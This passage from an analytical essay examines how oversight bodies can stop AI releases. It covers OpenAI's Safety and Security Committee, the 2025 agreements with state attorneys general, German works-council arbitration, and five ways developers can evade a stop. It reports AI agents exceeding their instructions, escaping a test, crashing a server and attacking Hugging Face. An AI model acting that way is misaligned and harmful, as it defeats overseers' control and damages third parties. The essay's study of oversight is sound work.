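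Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff mattered because it changed the value of the worst outcome. If nobody could have hired the whole staff, a mass departure would have stopped the work, at least for a while. Directors who agreed with Toner's remark might have valued that outcome at 5, and would then have stood firm whatever the staff did.

One case can't show which of the board's weaknesses was decisive. This one also tested the power to dismiss a chief executive, which is more personal than a power to stop a launch. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees who threatened to resign over a popular leader and a large share sale might complain about a six-week delay to a model but stay.

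### What replaced the old board's powers

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could contest the plan, and OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not. States seldom intervene like this in a company's charter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but the nonprofit kept several powers over it.

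The most important belongs to the Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Other terms support this power:

- The committee is part of the nonprofit, and a contract gives it a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
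- On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- If the nonprofit and the company disagree about the staff and resources the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.
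- Senior people from the company are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and directors of the nonprofit twice a year.
- The attorney general receives 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights over its directors.

Delaware obtained similar commitments. Its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

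These terms correct some of the faults of 2023. The committee's chair has a right to information that Toner evidently didn't have, and a public official can now go to court to uphold the nonprofit's powers. But the attorney general gets 21 days' notice of changes in the company's structure, and no such notice before a risky launch or after an accident. The agreement also mentions halting releases but not training runs. The right of approval may cover training, since it extends to the company's practices in developing models, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

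The people who hold the powers are a larger worry. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, points out that the nonprofit and the company shared all but one of their directors. A nonprofit director who disapproved of how the company's board handled a launch would have to vote to dismiss her colleagues and probably herself. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed.

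### Two delays and several pauses

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and that at other times its requests for more data had held up a model. He recalled no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in its September review of the agreements and finds it encouraging, but notes that nobody has said when or why the committee acted.

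Two requests are too few to show that the power would hold. A company that resisted half of all such requests would still comply with two in a row 25% of the time. Kolter also spoke of requests rather than orders, and both delays may have been short.

The September review rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found the company compliant on 5 and presumed it compliant on another 8, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged the company potentially noncompliant on 3: the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the promise of a majority of independent directors. It classed the other 4 as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. OpenAI still had to name a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, two of the nonprofit's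 11 directors then served only on its board.

A lack of resources is probably the most serious problem. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Lopatto and Field (2026) report Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If none of them works for the committee, its members must rely on the company's staff to tell them when to worry about the company.

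The escape of OpenAI's agents shows how much this matters. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee any of this before the attack.

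OpenAI then paused some training and testing in August as Astra approached a critical level of hacking ability. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after agents had exceeded their instructions, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version it had planned to release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes that delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise presents the decision as the company's.

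Neither account mentions the committee, so the best guess is that management made these decisions. The committee might have asked for them privately, or management might have expected it to object. Either would be evidence that the power works without open conflict. But OpenAI also had lawsuits, angry politicians and an attack on another company to consider, and these might have led to the same decisions without a committee.

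On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

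The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. He could have brought these claims without the 2025 agreement. The agreement also promises his office timely information, but The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, but he evidently did not learn what he wanted to know from regular meetings.

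### Consent with an arbitrator in German workplaces

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them in dealings with their employer, offer a less contentious precedent. The Works Constitution Act requires employers to get the council's consent on certain subjects, including working hours, holiday schedules and any technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Many AI tools fall under that last item because they record what their users do. If an employer introduces such a tool without consent, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

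If the two sides deadlock, either can call an arbitration board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. A labour court appoints the chair if the sides can't agree on one. The board first votes without the chair. If that vote is tied, it discusses the matter further and the chair joins the second vote. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement, and the employer pays the costs. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it must assess the use of AI. The employer pays for the expert too, but the two sides still have to agree on the details.

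Surveys of works councils have generally found that only a minority take a dispute to arbitration in any year or two. Arbitration can still affect the disputes that are settled without it. In the earlier dispute, a developer wants 2 weeks of outside testing and an oversight body wants 12. Suppose both expect an arbitrator to choose 7, and each would concede one week to avoid arbitration. The developer would then accept up to 8 weeks and the body would accept as few as 6, so they would probably settle somewhere in that range.

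The settlement also depends on who pays for arbitration. If the developer bore the whole cost, equal to two weeks, it would accept up to 9 weeks and the body would insist on at least 7. The settlement would move about a week in the body's favour, even if neither side called the arbitrator. We would expect arbitration to be rare if both sides could predict the award, but a low rate could also mean that councils are timid or lack the time to fight.

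This design has two advantages over a plain veto. A body that refuses everything can't block a developer indefinitely, because the arbitrator will decide. And a developer gains nothing by waiting for the members to give in, because its tool stays switched off while they argue. An AI version would need a much faster timetable, perhaps ten days for a launch, and arbitrators who understand the tests.

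The comparison has limits. A works council can't veto a product or the closure of a factory, so Germany has never tested this kind of consent on the decisions that matter most to a company's survival. Employees also have to set up a council before they can use its rights, and fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have one, though most large ones do. Finally, council members work beside the people affected and see the new software on their own screens, while an AI oversight body would have to arrange a way to get that kind of knowledge.

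### How a developer can empty a power to stop

A developer has at least five ways to escape a stop without openly defying it, and each needs a different safeguard.

| Method | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | OpenAI's staff prepared to continue their work at Microsoft | A stop that binds every large developer |
| Amendment | A supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change its trust's powers | Changes need the consent of someone outside the company |
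| Replacing members | Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats | Fixed terms, outside appointment and removal only for cause |
| Late notice | Toner learned of ChatGPT after its launch | No launch until the body has had a complete file for a set time |
| Redefinition | A company calls a launch a "preview" | A definition based on who can use the model and what it can reach |

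Exit is the hardest to prevent. If a stop on training had also applied to Microsoft, OpenAI's staff could not have resumed the work by moving there, but they could still have gone abroad. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) presents OpenAI's commitment to remain in California as one of Bonta's successes. His office must receive 21 days' notice before either headquarters leaves, which gives his lawyers time to respond. But a developer can move its engineers and computing elsewhere without moving its headquarters.

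OpenAI's agreement is fairly hard to amend, because neither party can end it alone. The committee's own authority is less secure, because the nonprofit must warn the attorney general before materially changing it but doesn't need his consent. Removing the power to halt a release would presumably break the agreement, but narrowing the list of matters that come to the committee might not.

Shareholders would find it difficult to purge the company's board. Those holding two-thirds of the votes can dismiss directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the nonprofit can appoint replacements. The nonprofit owned 26% of the shares in October 2025. If it voted against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be voted in favor. The committee's members have less protection, because the agreement gives them no fixed terms and doesn't limit the reasons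 for replacing them.

Under California's notice rules, a notice that lacks the required facts doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't begin. A charter could apply the same rule to releases by giving the body 14 days from when it has every test result and incident log. The charter would also need to require developers to report incidents immediately, because a file submitted before launch would come too late to help with agents that escape during a test.

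Redefinition may become the preferred method, because the most worrying events of 2026 happened before any release. OpenAI's older safety framework covers models the company uses internally, but the one it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law mostly covers models it provides to others. A body whose power begins at "release" would have had no authority over the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

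In January 2024 a German works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT at work. The employees used it in a web browser through their own accounts, and the employer couldn't see what they typed. The court rejected the request because it found that the employer had not introduced a means of monitoring them. The decision was reasonable, since the rule requiring the council's consent exists to prevent monitoring, but the same tool on company accounts might well have needed that consent.

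For AI, a sensible definition of a launch would cover any use of a model by people outside a named test team, and any test of agents that could do serious damage if they escaped. The oversight body should decide doubtful cases, with an appeal to a court, because a developer that decides for itself what counts as a launch can avoid the power altogether.

A developer needs only one of these methods to work. Even if each of the five safeguards independently held 90% of the time, all of them would hold together only about 59% of the time. A body with a limited budget should therefore strengthen its weakest safeguard before improving the others. At OpenAI, the weakest is probably notice, because the committee can't stop something its members haven't heard about.

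### What would count as a successful stop

OpenAI could publish details of the two delays Kolter described, including which models they concerned, how long they lasted, what the company had planned to do and what changed as a result. The report it must make on its mission at least once a year would be an obvious place for them.

A long record of accepting small delays would be weak evidence that a company would accept a large one. The body would need to make 29 requests in a row without resistance to be 95% confident that the company resists fewer than one in ten, and most of those requests would be for minor things. A single hard case would be more informative. In such a case, the body would stop a launch that managers had announced and badly wanted, delaying it for months at a cost of several hundred million dollars. A year later, the body's members would still hold their seats and nobody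 would have continued the work elsewhere.

The observed tests that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for could answer part of this question sooner. If a developer withdrew a live model for an hour, or halted a large training run and restarted it, observers would learn whether the company knows how to stop, but not whether its managers would obey an order to stop when doing so was expensive.

If a committee inside a company wins a hard case against its managers, sceptics will have to concede that a charter can be enough. If such stops hold only when a court or regulator backs them, advocates of hard powers should spend less effort on company charters and more on legislation. California's lawsuit may provide some early evidence, because if a judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests models, the court will soon learn whether the company complies.
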